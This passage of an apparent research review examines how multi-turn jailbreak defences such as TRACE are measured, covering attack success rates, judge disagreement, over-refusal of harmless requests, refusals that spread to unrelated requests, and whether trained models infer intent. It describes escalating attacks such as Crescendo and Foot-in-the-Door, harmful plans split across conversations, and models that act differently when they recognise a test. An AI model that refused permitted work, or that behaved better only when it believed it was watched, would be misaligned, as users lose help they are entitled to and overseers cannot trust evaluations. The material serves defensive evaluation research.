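| 3 | 67.5% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 21.7% |
| 10 | 90.8% | 38.3% |

A developer could accurately report the trained model's attack success rate as 12% or as 38%, depending on the number of attempts allowed, so neither figure means much without that number.

The failure rate by turn is the share of replies at a given turn that are harmful. It helps show where in a conversation the model is weak, but the conversations that reach a late turn may not be typical. Under attack, the model trained with TRACE chose to answer in full at 97% of first turns and to decline at 76% of seventh turns. Most of this change is probably due to the model growing more cautious. But short attacks never reach a seventh turn, and some longer ones end as soon as they succeed, so the conversations still running at turn 7 include few of the model's early failures.

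A third measure is the share of conversations that stay safe throughout. It can be low even when the failure rate per turn looks good. If the model fails with probability $f$ at each of $T$ turns, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - (1-f)^T$$

If a model has an independent 2% chance of failing at each turn, its chance of failing at least once in 20 turns is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. To keep 99% of 20-turn conversations free of failures, the chance of failure per turn could be only about 0.05%.

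Real failures are not independent. With a failure rate of 2% per turn, the share of 20-turn conversations containing a failure could be anywhere from 2%, if the same conversations fail at every turn, to 40%, if none fails more than once. Testers therefore have to count the conversations that contain a failure instead of calculating the share from the rate per turn. Scoring only the last reply is even worse, and would have missed most of the failures that remained after training in Hu and colleagues' tests.

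**Attacker effort.** None of these measures distinguishes a model that gives in at once from one that gives in after fifty tries. *TRACE* therefore also reports the effort per success,

$$c = \frac{\bar b}{s}$$

where $\bar b$ is the average effort the attacker spends on a goal, including the goals it fails to achieve, and $s$ is the attack success rate. Suppose an attack takes four turns per goal on average and succeeds 80% of the time. Each success then costs five turns. If training raises the average to six turns and cuts the success rate to 20%, each success costs 30 turns, six times as much.

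By this measure, TRACE made attacks on Llama-3.1-8B take between 3.1 and 122 times as much effort, depending on the attack. The top figure comes from an attack called ICON, which succeeded on 104 of 120 goals against the untrained model and on only two after training. One more success after training would have cut the multiplier to about 81. The researchers counted effort in turns for some attacks and in attempts, search steps or reformulations for others, so the multipliers can't be averaged into one score and don't translate directly into an attacker's time or money.

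### Replayed, adaptive and human attacks

A replayed test sends every model the same user messages, fixed in advance. This takes few resources, is repeatable, and suits comparisons between models. Ma and colleagues test their models this way. The weakness, as in training on scripted messages, is that the script can't react to a refusal as a real attacker would.

In an adaptive test, a live attacker, usually another model, writes each message in response to the last reply. TRACE's main results come from such tests. Adaptive tests are closer to a real attack, but the score depends on the attacker's skill and persistence as well as on the model. For example, Shen and colleagues' attacker got past TurnGate far more often when it had several rounds of attempts. The judge also matters more, because its verdicts often guide the attacker. If the judge wrongly marks an attack as successful, the attack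 ends early and counts as a success.

Human testers are slower and more expensive than automated attackers, but they find failures that automated attackers miss, as Li and colleagues' red-teamers showed. Replaying their messages to a new model, as Ma and colleagues do with MHJ, keeps their ideas but not their ability to react to the new model's replies. Even so, MHJ was the hardest of the five test sets. Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the label-only reward, replied safely in 58.5% of MHJ conversations, compared with 96.6% to 99.5% in the other four sets. The average of 90.4% doesn't show this gap because it gives each set equal weight.

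Scores from different kinds of test can't be compared directly, even for the same model. Ma and colleagues' model failed in 9.6% of conversations on average, and TRACE's gave way on 14.5% of goals, but these figures don't show which method is better. Both teams started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which, before either team trained it, failed 40.1% of the time in Ma and colleagues' tests and 74.9% in TRACE's. That difference of almost 35 points came from the testing. Ma and colleagues replayed each script once and scored only the final reply, while the TRACE team let live attackers make several attempts at most goals. The goals and the judges differed too. To compare the methods, somebody would have to run both trained models through the same attacks.

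### How far judges disagree

People rarely read thousands of test replies, so another model usually decides which ones are harmful. Ma and colleagues checked how much the choice of judge matters by collecting verdicts from six outside judges on 3,738 conversations. They measured agreement with the $\phi$ coefficient, which is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when their verdicts are unrelated. Every pair agreed more than chance would predict, but only moderately.

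Two judges can produce the same attack success rate even when they agree only moderately on which replies to flag. Suppose each judge flags 20 of 100 replies, and 12 of those replies are flagged by both. Each judge gives an attack success rate of 20%, but they disagree about 16 replies and $\phi$ is only 0.5.

The main figures also differed in practice. The next table shows the share of conversations that each judge rated safe, before and after training with the label-only reward. CoSafe is a set of 1,400 conversations designed to test whether a model notices harm when messages refer back to earlier ones.

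| Judge | CoSafe: untrained Llama | CoSafe: trained | MHJ: untrained Llama | MHJ: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 42.4% | 73.6% | 50.9% | 74.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.6% | 86.1% | 48.5% | 69.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 73.1% | 93.6% | 49.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 84.9% | 98.4% | 38.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 90.1% | 99.1% | 47.3% | 69.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% | 100.0% | 60.3% | 77.8% |

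On CoSafe, the untrained model is either unsafe more than half the time or almost perfectly safe, depending on the judge, and the apparent benefit of training ranges from 2.6 to 31.2 points. The judges also disagree about the absolute scores on MHJ, but they all find that training improves safety by 17.5 to 24.0 points. The MHJ gain is therefore much easier to believe than any single score in the table. The judges' relative strictness also varies by dataset, with GPT-5 mini the harshest on MHJ but one of the more lenient on CoSafe.

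Ma and colleagues argue that changing the judge shifts all the methods' scores together and leaves their ranking essentially unchanged. Their own label-only method fits this claim fairly well. On Qwen3-8B, it came first or second in all 25 combinations of five additional judges and five test sets. The claim holds less well for other methods. X-Boundary's safe rate for Llama on AdvBench goals was 97.9% with GPT-5 mini as the judge but 36.8% with Qwen3Guard, below the untrained model's 65.3% with the same judge. This is possibly because X-Boundary disrupts the model's harmful answers without always replacing them with a clear refusal, and some judges may flag the result.

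On AdvBench, ordinary DPO raised Llama's safe rate from 54.5% to 61.6% according to GPT-5 mini, but lowered it according to all five other judges. This reversal doesn't appear in the other test sets, so the untrained model's AdvBench figures may be wrong. A developer who used only one judge would have had no reason to check them.

Judges' mistakes also compound over a conversation. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag about 18% of safe 20-turn conversations. As models improve, a growing share of the reported failures will be the judge's mistakes. People should read a sample of the flagged conversations, and a sample of the unflagged ones to see what the judge misses.

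### Refusal of harmless requests

Most tests of over-refusal use single messages that sound dangerous but aren't. *TRACE* used two such tests, XSTest (250 prompts) and PHTest (2,077 prompts). Training barely changed the share of prompts answered in full, which averaged 93.3% across the two tests for the trained Llama model and 93.0% for the untrained one.

Ma and colleagues found a much larger cost. They used XSTest and XSB, a newer set of 340 harmless prompts. These are the shares of prompts that the models refused:

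| Model and test | Untrained | Label-only reward | Judge's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 10.0% | 20.4% | 21.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSB | 30.0% | 54.4% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, XSTest | 7.2% | 26.4% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, XSB | 15.6% | 56.8% | 42.6% |

They describe this as somewhat higher over-refusal, which understates it, since a model refused more than half of a set of harmless prompts. For Llama, the increase comes from the training rather than the instructions to assess and decide, because the model refused 8.0% of XSTest with those instructions alone.

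Differences in scoring explain little of the gap between the two teams' results. On XSTest, the untrained Llama did not fully answer 7.2% of the time in one study and refused 10.0% of the time in the other. After training, these rates were 6.4% and 20.4%, respectively.

TRACE's training data includes 600 sensitive but harmless conversations, while Ma and colleagues took their harmless conversations from a general collection. This difference may well explain TRACE's result on PHTest, which improved during the stage that used the 600 conversations. It can't fully explain the XSTest result, because the model already answered 94.4% of those prompts before that stage. TRACE also trains the model to answer the early turns of attacks and gives it a middle option between answering and declining. Ma and colleagues' label-only method trains a choice between two options at the last turn, and half of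 its training conversations call for refusal. These differences seem likely to matter, but neither team tested them separately.

Single prompts are also an incomplete test of a model that has learned to judge trajectories. Each prompt is the first turn of a new conversation, and TRACE's model answers nearly all first turns, even in attacks. A model could therefore score well on XSTest and still refuse harmless requests at turn 7. *TRACE* reports that its model almost never detected signs of manipulation at any turn of benign conversations, which is some reassurance. But the benign conversations in its dataset avoid sensitive topics, where wrongful refusals are most likely.

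### Refusal over a whole conversation

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) introduces XSB and a conversational version, MS-XSB. MS-XSB has 30 scenarios, such as a translation exercise, a sociology course or a world with magic, each with 20 prompts. Many of the prompts would be unsafe by themselves, but the researchers consider them all safe within their scenario. The replies were classified by people rather than by a judge model.

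All four models tested became less helpful as the conversations went on. DeepSeek-R1 did best, fully answering 70% of prompts over the first five turns but only 56% over all 20. These figures imply a rate of about 51% for turns 6 to 20. Qwen2-VL, the most cautious model, fell from just under 40% over the first five turns to 27% over all 20.

These figures probably overstate the problem. The researchers gave the model the scenario only at the first turn. After that, it received the new prompt and up to four of its latest replies. By turn 20, the model may have had little sign that it was translating homework or describing a magical world, and refusing an alarming prompt without that context can be reasonable. The labels are also open to dispute, because attackers use fictional and academic settings as cover. A cleaner test would keep the whole conversation in the input and compare the same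 prompt at turn 2 and turn 20.

**Recovery after an explanation.** A wrongful refusal does less damage if the user can reverse it by explaining their purpose. Zheng and colleagues measure this with a checklist for each request, averaging 18 pieces of harmless information that the user needs. When simulated users gave their purpose in the first message, the models supplied between 25.1% and 72.1% of the items. When users explained only after an initial reply, 13 of the 14 models eventually supplied more items than when they were told the purpose at the start. This doesn't mean it is better to explain late, because an item counts if it appears anywhere in the conversation, and the longer conversations averaged four replies.

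The more useful result is that the next reply depended on what the user said after a refusal. Explaining the purpose raised the reply's usefulness by 16.4 points above the model's average and its harm score by 0.32 on a five-point scale. Repeating the request with the purpose attached raised usefulness about as much, by 14.9 points, but raised the harm score by 0.84. Objecting without new information lowered usefulness by 7.1 points. A model that behaves this way is responding to evidence and not just to pressure, as training on trajectories should teach it to do. Neither TRACE nor Ma and colleagues' method has been tested this way, so whether their models can reverse a mistaken decision is unknown.

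After refusing one request, a model can go on to refuse unrelated ones. For *The Violation State*, DeVilling (2026) ran 40 conversations by hand in ChatGPT's web interface in November 2025, with GPT-5.1. In 30 of them, he uploaded a watermarked property photo and asked ChatGPT to remove the text, then to recreate the room. ChatGPT refused both requests. He then asked for four harmless images in each conversation, including an abstract pattern and a coffee cup, and ChatGPT refused 116 of these 120 requests. In the ten control conversations, which began with the harmless requests, it refused none of 40.

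The refusals continued for as long as he tested, up to about nine minutes, and in 13 conversations ChatGPT's replies attributed them to the earlier requests. A request for a short program succeeded every time, so the block applied only to images. This looks more like a filter around the image tool than a decision by the language model, though the experiment can't settle that. The control conversations also had no uploaded photo, so the upload may have contributed to the refusals. The results come from one person testing one product on one day.

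The effect is still worth testing for, because training on trajectories could produce something similar. The model learns to treat earlier turns, including its own refusals, as evidence about later ones. If a user has just asked for help turning up at a former partner's door, the model should be wary of a follow-up question about train times, but it has no reason to refuse a request for a picture of a coffee cup. A simple test is to send unrelated harmless requests both after a refusal and in a new conversation, then compare the refusal rates. Newer systems may also have this problem, since Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists "caution that builds up" among the patterns developers should know about.

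### Why most stops may be mistaken

Test sets often contain about as many harmful conversations as harmless ones. Harmful conversations are much rarer in real use, so at the same error rates, a stop is more likely to be a wrongful refusal.

Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and that a model stops 90% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the rest. Out of a million conversations:

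| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 999,900 |
| Stopped | 90 | 9,999 |

Only 90 of the model's 10,089 stops (0.9%) are correct, even though the model would look excellent on a balanced test. It stops 111 innocent people for every attacker. For half of its stops to be correct, it could stop only about 1 in 11,000 harmless conversations.

The 1% in this example is a rate for ordinary traffic, so an XSTest score can't replace it, because XSTest consists entirely of alarming prompts. If 1 in 100 harmless conversations is as alarming as these prompts, and the model refuses 20% of those and none of the others, it wrongly stops 0.2% of harmless conversations, and about 4% of its stops are correct.

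Small tests can't show that a model's rate of wrongful refusal is very low. If a model refuses none of $n$ harmless requests, its true refusal rate could be as high as about $3/n$, at the 95% confidence level. For 300 requests, that is 1%. To show that the model wrongly stops fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations, a developer would need to test about 30,000 of them, preferably drawn from real use, and find no refusals.

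**Choosing a milder response.** Given these numbers, the model can still stop in some cases, but its response should suit the people who will mostly receive it. Let $H$ be the harm that stopping one attack prevents and $C$ the harm done by refusing one innocent person. In the example, refusal does more good than harm if $90H > 9{,}999C$, which requires $H$ to be more than 111 times $C$.

Suppose that redirecting the user to a safer task prevents 90% as much harm as a refusal and burdens an innocent user a fifth as much. Refusal then prevents an extra $9H$ of harm but adds $7{,}999C$ of burden, so it is the better choice only if $H$ is more than about 890 times $C$. Help with a weapon that could kill many people clearly meets that condition. For most everyday misuse, redirection or a question about the user's purpose will work better.

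A mild first response also gives the model time to collect more evidence. If a second check with the same error rates examined only the 10,089 stopped conversations, it would flag 81 harmful ones and about 100 harmless ones, so nearly half the remaining stops would be correct. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Running the same model twice would help much less, because it would probably misjudge the same conversations again.

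*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. The company still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, where a missed attack could be catastrophic.

### Developers' own conversation tests

Anthropic tests its models on elections, among other subjects. In one test, another model plays a user who tries over several messages to get Claude to break the rules, for example by producing false information about how to vote. Anthropic's policy experts write the instructions for the simulated user. The score is the share of conversations in which Claude responds appropriately throughout, so a conversation with one bad reply counts as a failure.

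In October 2026, Anthropic reported these results with no added instructions and with the standing instructions used on claude.ai:

| Model | No added instructions | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 98% |

The share of conversations with a failure fell from 7% to 1% in one setting and from 13% to 2% in the other. In the single-message version of the test, Haiku 5.5 handled all 300 harmful requests safely, so that version could not have measured much further progress. The model also refused only one of 300 legitimate requests, but because these were single messages too, the results don't show whether it becomes too wary of a voter who asks many questions in a row.

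Anthropic's reports on its larger models describe results from conversations mostly in words rather than numbers. In child-safety tests, Opus 5 handled every harmful single message safely and consistently refused to give meaningful help in conversations, though it sometimes accepted an innocent-sounding framing until the bad intent became clear. The Opus 5 system card reports that the model gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8 on a new set of election conversations and behaved about the same in other conversations. Anthropic says Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about the end goal of a request earlier in a conversation than previous models did. This is the closest any of these reports comes to measuring when a model stops, and it would be more useful as a number of turns.

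Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the underlying model gave undesirable responses to harmful single messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations. The safety instructions on claude.ai improved both results. But Haiku 4.5's election score was lower on claude.ai than without added instructions, so a developer can't assume that such instructions always help.

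Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The judge used signs inside the model as well as its written output. The audit covers general behaviour, not the conversation tests described here, but a simulated user who keeps pushing against the same rule for several messages is probably not hard to recognise. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness makes the model behave better or worse. If it makes the model more careful, scores like 99% are too high.

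## Whether trained models recognise intent or familiar patterns

A trained model could do well on safety tests in two ways. It could work out what the user is trying to achieve, then refuse when its next reply would help with something harmful. Or it could learn what the attacks in its training data usually look like, such as a research pretext followed by increasingly specific questions, and refuse when a conversation looks similar enough.

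If the model infers purpose, it should recognise styles of attack that were not in its training data. It should also distinguish a harmful conversation from a matched benign one, because the two differ mainly in purpose. If it only matches patterns, it should do badly at both. It might give the location to the user looking for a former partner because that user writes in an unfamiliar style, and refuse the user with the debt because that user asks similar questions.

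Few models will fit exactly into either category, recognising intent or recognising familiar patterns. A series of questions that gradually narrows down someone's address is a pattern, and a model that could detect it in any wording would be hard to distinguish from one that understood the purpose. The practical questions are how far the learned behaviour extends beyond the training data, and whether it changes in response to a different purpose when the wording is nearly the same.

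### Attacks absent from training

The tests in *TRACE* included two kinds of attack that were held out of training. Foot-in-the-Door moves from small requests to larger ones, and AMA approaches its goal through analogies. The table compares them with the five attacks that supplied the training data. STAIR is the method that trains models to reason before answering, but only on single requests.

| Attack | No defence | STAIR | TRACE |
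|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five attacks in TRACE's training | 79.0% | 35.2% | 12.5% |
| Foot-in-the-Door (held out) | 80.8% | 24.2% | 20.0% |
| AMA (held out) | 48.3% | 20.0% | 19.2% |

TRACE prevented about 84% of the familiar attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with 75% for Foot-in-the-Door and 60% for AMA. A model that had only memorised its training attacks would have done much worse on those two, so some of what it learned must apply to unfamiliar attacks.

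But the held-out attacks were partly familiar. Foot-in-the-Door and Crescendo both escalate gradually, and Crescendo was in the training data. Gradual escalation is also one of the 11 signs the model learns to look for, and the researchers say it mirrors the psychology behind Foot-in-the-Door. The attacker's prose may have been familiar too, because Qwen3-32B was the main attacker in every test and wrote the attacks in two of the three pairings that produced the training data.

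STAIR's results are a bigger problem for the idea that TRACE learned to recognise intent over a conversation. AMA achieved 23 of its 120 goals against TRACE and 24 against STAIR, which had never been trained on multi-turn attacks. STAIR resists the attack partly by refusing many requests, including harmless ones. It fully answered only 44.1% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, while TRACE answered 93.0%. TRACE is clearly more selective, but the held-out attack rates alone don't show that.

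Ma and colleagues used several test sets at different distances from their training data. These are the safe rates before and after training with the label-only reward:

| Test set | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench goals (the source of the training goals) | 54.5% → 98.8% | 49.2% → 97.1% |
| HarmBench goals, same kinds of attack | 62.5% → 99.5% | 52.5% → 97.6% |
| MultiBreak (automated, absent from training) | 59.8% → 96.6% | 23.8% → 97.6% |
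| CoSafe (automated, absent from training) | 84.9% → 98.4% | 82.6% → 99.3% |
| MHJ (written by people) | 38.0% → 58.5% | 22.3% → 75.2% |

The models did nearly as well on the two unfamiliar automated sets as on the training source, which would be hard to explain if they had only learned the five training attacks. They did worse on MHJ, whose attacks were written by people. Training removed 97% of the Llama model's failures on AdvBench goals but only 33% on MHJ. For the Qwen model, the figures were 94% and 68%.

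On the pattern hypothesis, the models learned to recognise habits that automated attackers share and people don't. That fits the results well, but MHJ is also difficult for other reasons. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) report the tactics used in MHJ in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* Of the 537 conversations, 156 use obfuscation, 146 use direct requests, and only 109 use harmless-looking requests that add up to a harmful one. Ma and colleagues don't report results by tactic, so it is unclear how much of the drop concerns accumulating intent.

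The difference between the two models is also hard to attribute to the training data, which was the same for both. One possible reason is that the Qwen model reasons in a thinking channel before it writes the two lines, while the Llama model has no such channel. More reasoning may help a model handle unfamiliar attacks, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Neither team tested its model on matched pairs, so the second prediction remains almost untested for models trained this way. Shen and colleagues tested their monitor on benign conversations that deliberately resembled harmful ones. It blocked about one in six of them, and its misses rose sharply when the subject changed from chemistry to cybersecurity or the reverse, which looks more like pattern matching than recognising intent. Zheng and colleagues found that models without this training gave more help when the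 same alarming request came with a harmless explanation, so those models do respond to a stated purpose. But a model can learn to react to the text of an explanation without working out what the user intends.

### Signs of manipulation by turn

If a model recognises intent as evidence of it accumulates, its assessment should change over the course of an attack. The model trained with *TRACE* behaves this way. Under attack, it reported at least one sign of manipulation on 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns, and it refused more often as these reports increased. In benign conversations, it reported almost no signs of manipulation at any turn.

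The benign result shows that the model doesn't simply treat every long conversation as an attack. The researchers also conclude that it reacts to manipulative framing rather than to superficial features of sensitive topics. That follows only if the benign conversations were about sensitive topics. The project's ordinary conversations avoided such topics, and the researchers don't say that the ones in this comparison were different.

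A model that reacted only to topic could produce the same two curves. Multi-turn attacks tend to start with something innocuous and move closer to the harmful subject with each turn, while a conversation about cooking stays on that topic.

The PHTest result is better evidence against the idea that the model judges by topic alone, because the prompts sound alarming and the model answered nearly all of them. But the prompts are single messages, so the result doesn't cover long, legitimate conversations about dangerous subjects, such as a toxicologist working through a series of related questions. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), which describes a detector that uses a model's internal activity, acknowledges that sustained technical discussion can produce activity resembling malicious planning. If that also happens in models trained to assess conversations,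 they will make their worst errors in conversations that the published curves leave out.

### Does the written judgement drive the reply?

Both methods have the model write a judgement before it replies, but that judgement may not be the reason for the reply. The model may choose an answer first and then write reasoning to fit it. *TRACE* cites 2023 research by Turpin and colleagues on this problem, and its two readings of the user are meant to prevent it.

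Ma and colleagues tested whether changing the model's judgement changes its reply. They took the final turns of 104 attacks that they had kept out of training and replaced the model's own two lines with standard text ending in a decision to comply or to refuse. The model then wrote only the reply.

Before training, the models followed the decision they were given. Every reply was safe when the decision was "refuse", but safety fell sharply when it was "comply". The objection therefore fails for these untrained models, because the written decision affects what comes next.

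After training, the models remained far safer than the untrained ones even when the researchers forced a decision to comply. The Llama model trained with the label-only reward was about as safe with the forced decision as with its own. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that training strengthened the reply as well as the decision, which seems right. The trained model must then be responding to something in the conversation itself when it writes the reply, as well as to its written decision.

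This can be consistent with the finding that models trained without the decision line were much less safe, because the line may help a model learn to refuse but matter less once it has learned. The extra protection also varies between models. When the researchers forced a refusal and then supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, the trained Llama model resisted much better than the untrained one, while the trained Qwen model did only slightly better.

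In a gentler test, the researchers let chance change the decision by drawing 1,248 replies from each model to direct harmful requests, using different sampling settings. In the few cases where the untrained Llama model switched to "comply", about two thirds of the replies were harmful, compared with almost none when it stayed with "refuse". The trained models almost never switched to "comply".

None of these tests shows that the model reached its decision by working out the user's intent. The forced text replaced both the line about intent and the decision, so their effects can't be separated. When the researchers removed the intent line during training, most of the safety remained. The model may still infer intent without writing it down, but the written line seems to contribute less to safety than the decision that follows it.

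**Where training changes the output.** Ma and colleagues also compared the trained model with an untrained model that had the same instructions. At each position $i$ in a fixed reply, they measured

$$D_i = \sum_v p_i(v)\,\log\frac{p_i(v)}{q_i(v)}$$

where $p_i(v)$ and $q_i(v)$ are the probabilities that the trained and untrained models give to token $v$. The value is zero if the two models agree exactly and grows as they diverge. The differences were spread over the early positions, peaked around where the decision usually appears, and then faded. Ma and colleagues conclude that training changes how the model assesses intent and commits to a decision.

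The set-up doesn't support that conclusion very well. The fixed reply came from the original model without the special instructions, so it contained no assessment or decision, and the positions labelled the assessment phase held the opening words of an ordinary answer. The result shows that the two models disagree about how to continue a reply that neither would normally have started. Using the trained model's own output as the fixed text would be a much better test.

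TRACE provides weaker evidence because it didn't overwrite any part of the assessment. It examined turns where the model had given the hostile reading an ambiguous score of 5 or 6. On those turns, the model's action shifted from declining to allowing as the score for the harmless reading rose from 2 to 8. This pattern is consistent with the scores guiding the action, but a model that had already chosen its action could also write scores to match.

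### Signals inside and outside the model

A model's internal activity can provide evidence in addition to written judgements. If the model tracks accumulating intent, this activity should separate attacks from harmless conversations, and giving the model more of the conversation should make the separation clearer.

Sheta and colleagues tested this with GradSafe, an existing detector for single prompts. The detector attaches a short compliant reply, such as "Sure", to the user's text and calculates how training on that reply would change the model. Unsafe requests tend to produce changes in a similar direction. The score is

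$$S(x) = \cos\big(\nabla_{\theta_S}\mathcal{L}(x \oplus t,\, t),\ g_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

where $x$ is the user's text, $t$ is the compliant reply, $\theta_S$ is a safety-relevant subset of the model's parameters, and $g_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the average direction for known unsafe prompts. For conversations, they scored every run of $W$ consecutive user messages and kept the highest score.

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With Llama-3.1-8B and three-message windows, the AUC was 0.98 for MHJ attacks against 183 machine-written conversations about subjects like cooking and travel. It fell to 0.76 against 2,000 real conversations of similar length to the attacks. The threshold that worked best on the machine-written conversations flagged 9% of those but 91% of the real ones. The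 curves for TRACE could be too favourable for the same reason, since its benign conversations were also easy to tell from attacks.

More context made the signal weaker:

| User messages scored together | MHJ attacks | Successful Crescendo attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 |

The pattern also held for the MHJ tactic in which harmless-looking requests add up. The detector's AUC on this tactic fell from 0.80 with single messages to 0.70 with seven-message windows. The detector seems to pick up individual suspicious messages, which the surrounding conversation dilutes. Successful Crescendo attacks scored no higher than real harmless conversations, and they scored lower with longer windows, probably because their user messages are calm and formal and the harmful content appears in the model's replies.

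These results are evidence against the idea that ordinary models have a ready-made signal of accumulating intent that a detector can read. They are only weak evidence against such a signal in trained models, because Sheta and colleagues used models without multi-turn safety training and left out all the replies, so the detector never received the full trajectory. The results also depend on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, every AUC was between 0.55 and 0.59, and using all the messages worked best.

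Another approach is to measure how the model's internal state changes from one turn to the next. *NeuroFilter* (2026) does this for agents that handle private data, because a detector that checks one prompt at a time can miss a request split into innocent parts. The method takes the difference $a_t - a_{t-1}$, where $a_t$ is the model's internal activity after turn $t$, and divides it by the interval between the two. This might detect a change of direction that joining all the messages together would hide, although a legitimate conversation can also change direction.

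**The refusal signal.** Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, measured a signal connected with refusal. They took harmful prompts that the model refused and harmful prompts that it answered, and calculated the difference in average internal activity, $v^l$, at each layer $l$. The signal for a new input is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \cos\big(h^l(x), v^l\big)$$

where $h^l(x)$ is the activity at the last token and $L$ is the number of layers. A positive value means that the input looks more like the prompts the model refuses.

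The signal was positive for 93.0% of 200 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When a harmless question on a related topic and the model's answer came first, it was positive for 89.5%, or seven fewer requests. A single ordinary exchange therefore does little to hide an openly harmful request. But the last message was still openly harmful, so the test included no intent that built up over several messages for the model to recognise. Kwon and colleagues also say that the signal measures how close the model is to refusing, not whether the request is harmful.

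This is compatible with Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that harmful replies look more benign in the model's internal representations when more of the preceding conversation is included. They used attack conversations that steered the model towards a harmful reply, whereas Kwon and colleagues added one harmless exchange on a related topic before a blunt request.

In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) used a separate program to turn each message in a conversation into a point in a space where similar texts are close together. They then described the path from message to message, using features such as its length, its directness and how often it doubled back. The data came from 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models, and 69.6% of the attacks succeeded.

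A simple classifier predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUC of 0.99, but nearly all of its performance came from the number of turns. Failed attacks always ran to the eight-turn limit, while successful ones took 3.3 turns on average. When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least six, the AUC fell to 0.65–0.70. With only the first two turns, it was 0.61.

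The remaining signal only weakly predicts whether an attacker will succeed. The study describes it as an early fingerprint of adversarial conversations, but the experiment doesn't show that, because it included no harmless conversations for comparison. Every user had harmful intent, so intent can't explain why some attacks succeeded and others failed. The study is more useful as a warning that conversation length could produce an equally impressive and misleading result in a test of trained models.

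### The experiment that would separate the two explanations

Most tests compare harmful conversations in a familiar attack style with harmless conversations in an ordinary style. A model that infers purpose and a model that matches style would both do well, so the comparison can't distinguish them. A better test would include the other two combinations:

| Conversation | Model that infers purpose | Model that matches style |
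|---|---|---|
| Harmful purpose, familiar attack style | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmful purpose, unfamiliar style | Refuses | Answers |
| Harmless purpose, familiar attack style | Answers | Refuses |
| Harmless purpose, unfamiliar style | Answers | Answers |

Let $r_{HF}$, $r_{HU}$, $r_{BF}$ and $r_{BU}$ be the refusal rates in the four rows, from top to bottom. The effects of purpose and style are then

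$$E_{\text{purpose}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r_{HF} - r_{BF}) + (r_{HU} - r_{BU})\big]$$

$$E_{\text{style}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r_{HF} - r_{HU}) + (r_{BF} - r_{BU})\big]$$

A model that perfectly inferred purpose would score 1 for the effect of purpose and 0 for the effect of style, and one that only matched style would score the reverse. If the refusal rates were 95%, 60%, 30% and 5%, the effect of purpose would be 0.60 and the effect of style 0.30. That model would look excellent on the usual comparison of 95% with 5%, even though style accounts for a good part of its behaviour.

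The purpose must also depend on several messages, otherwise the model could identify it from one. In the running example, the early messages could describe either a former partner who has cut off contact or a character in the user's novel, with the same facts about their surroundings. The last message could ask which real town fits those facts or request a shorter summary. Only the conversation that describes the former partner and asks for the town would be harmful. A model that reacted only to the opening or only to the final request would refuse a harmless conversation.

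People should write at least some of the messages, since the results on MHJ suggest that models may learn the habits of automated attackers. The unfamiliar styles should not appear in the training data or in any list of signs the model has learned. With 300 conversations of each type, the margin of error on each refusal rate would be at most about 6 percentage points.

Refusal rates alone can't distinguish a model that missed the user's purpose from one that recognised it and helped anyway. *MTMCS-Bench* includes, for each dialogue, one true and one false statement about the user's underlying goal, written so that judging them requires the whole conversation. To tell the two cases apart, researchers could ask the model to judge such statements in a separate copy of each conversation, so that the question doesn't influence its reply.

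The last step would be to train two copies of the same model on equal numbers of conversations. In one training set, harmful conversations would mostly use familiar attack styles and harmless ones would not, as in most current data. In the other, each style would be equally common in harmful and harmless conversations. Developers would then test both models on styles absent from both training sets. If purpose had a larger effect on the second model's behaviour, that would show that better-matched data can teach a model to rely more on purpose. If the two models behaved alike, the shortcut of relying on style would have to come from somewhere else, such as the reward or the original model.

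## Harm spread over separate conversations

Even a model that inferred purpose perfectly could use only what it receives, and a new conversation normally starts with an empty history. Suppose the user looking for a former partner asks for the tidy summary on Monday. On Tuesday, they paste it into a new conversation without explanation and ask which town fits best. The request now looks like a geography puzzle, and someone writing a quiz could send the same words.

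How much evidence the model loses depends on how the plan is divided. Let $p$ be the share of users with a harmful purpose and $c_1, \dots, c_m$ one user's conversations. If the conversations are independent pieces of evidence, the odds that the user is harmful are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\prod_{j=1}^{m}\frac{P(c_j \mid \text{harmful})}{P(c_j \mid \text{harmless})}$$

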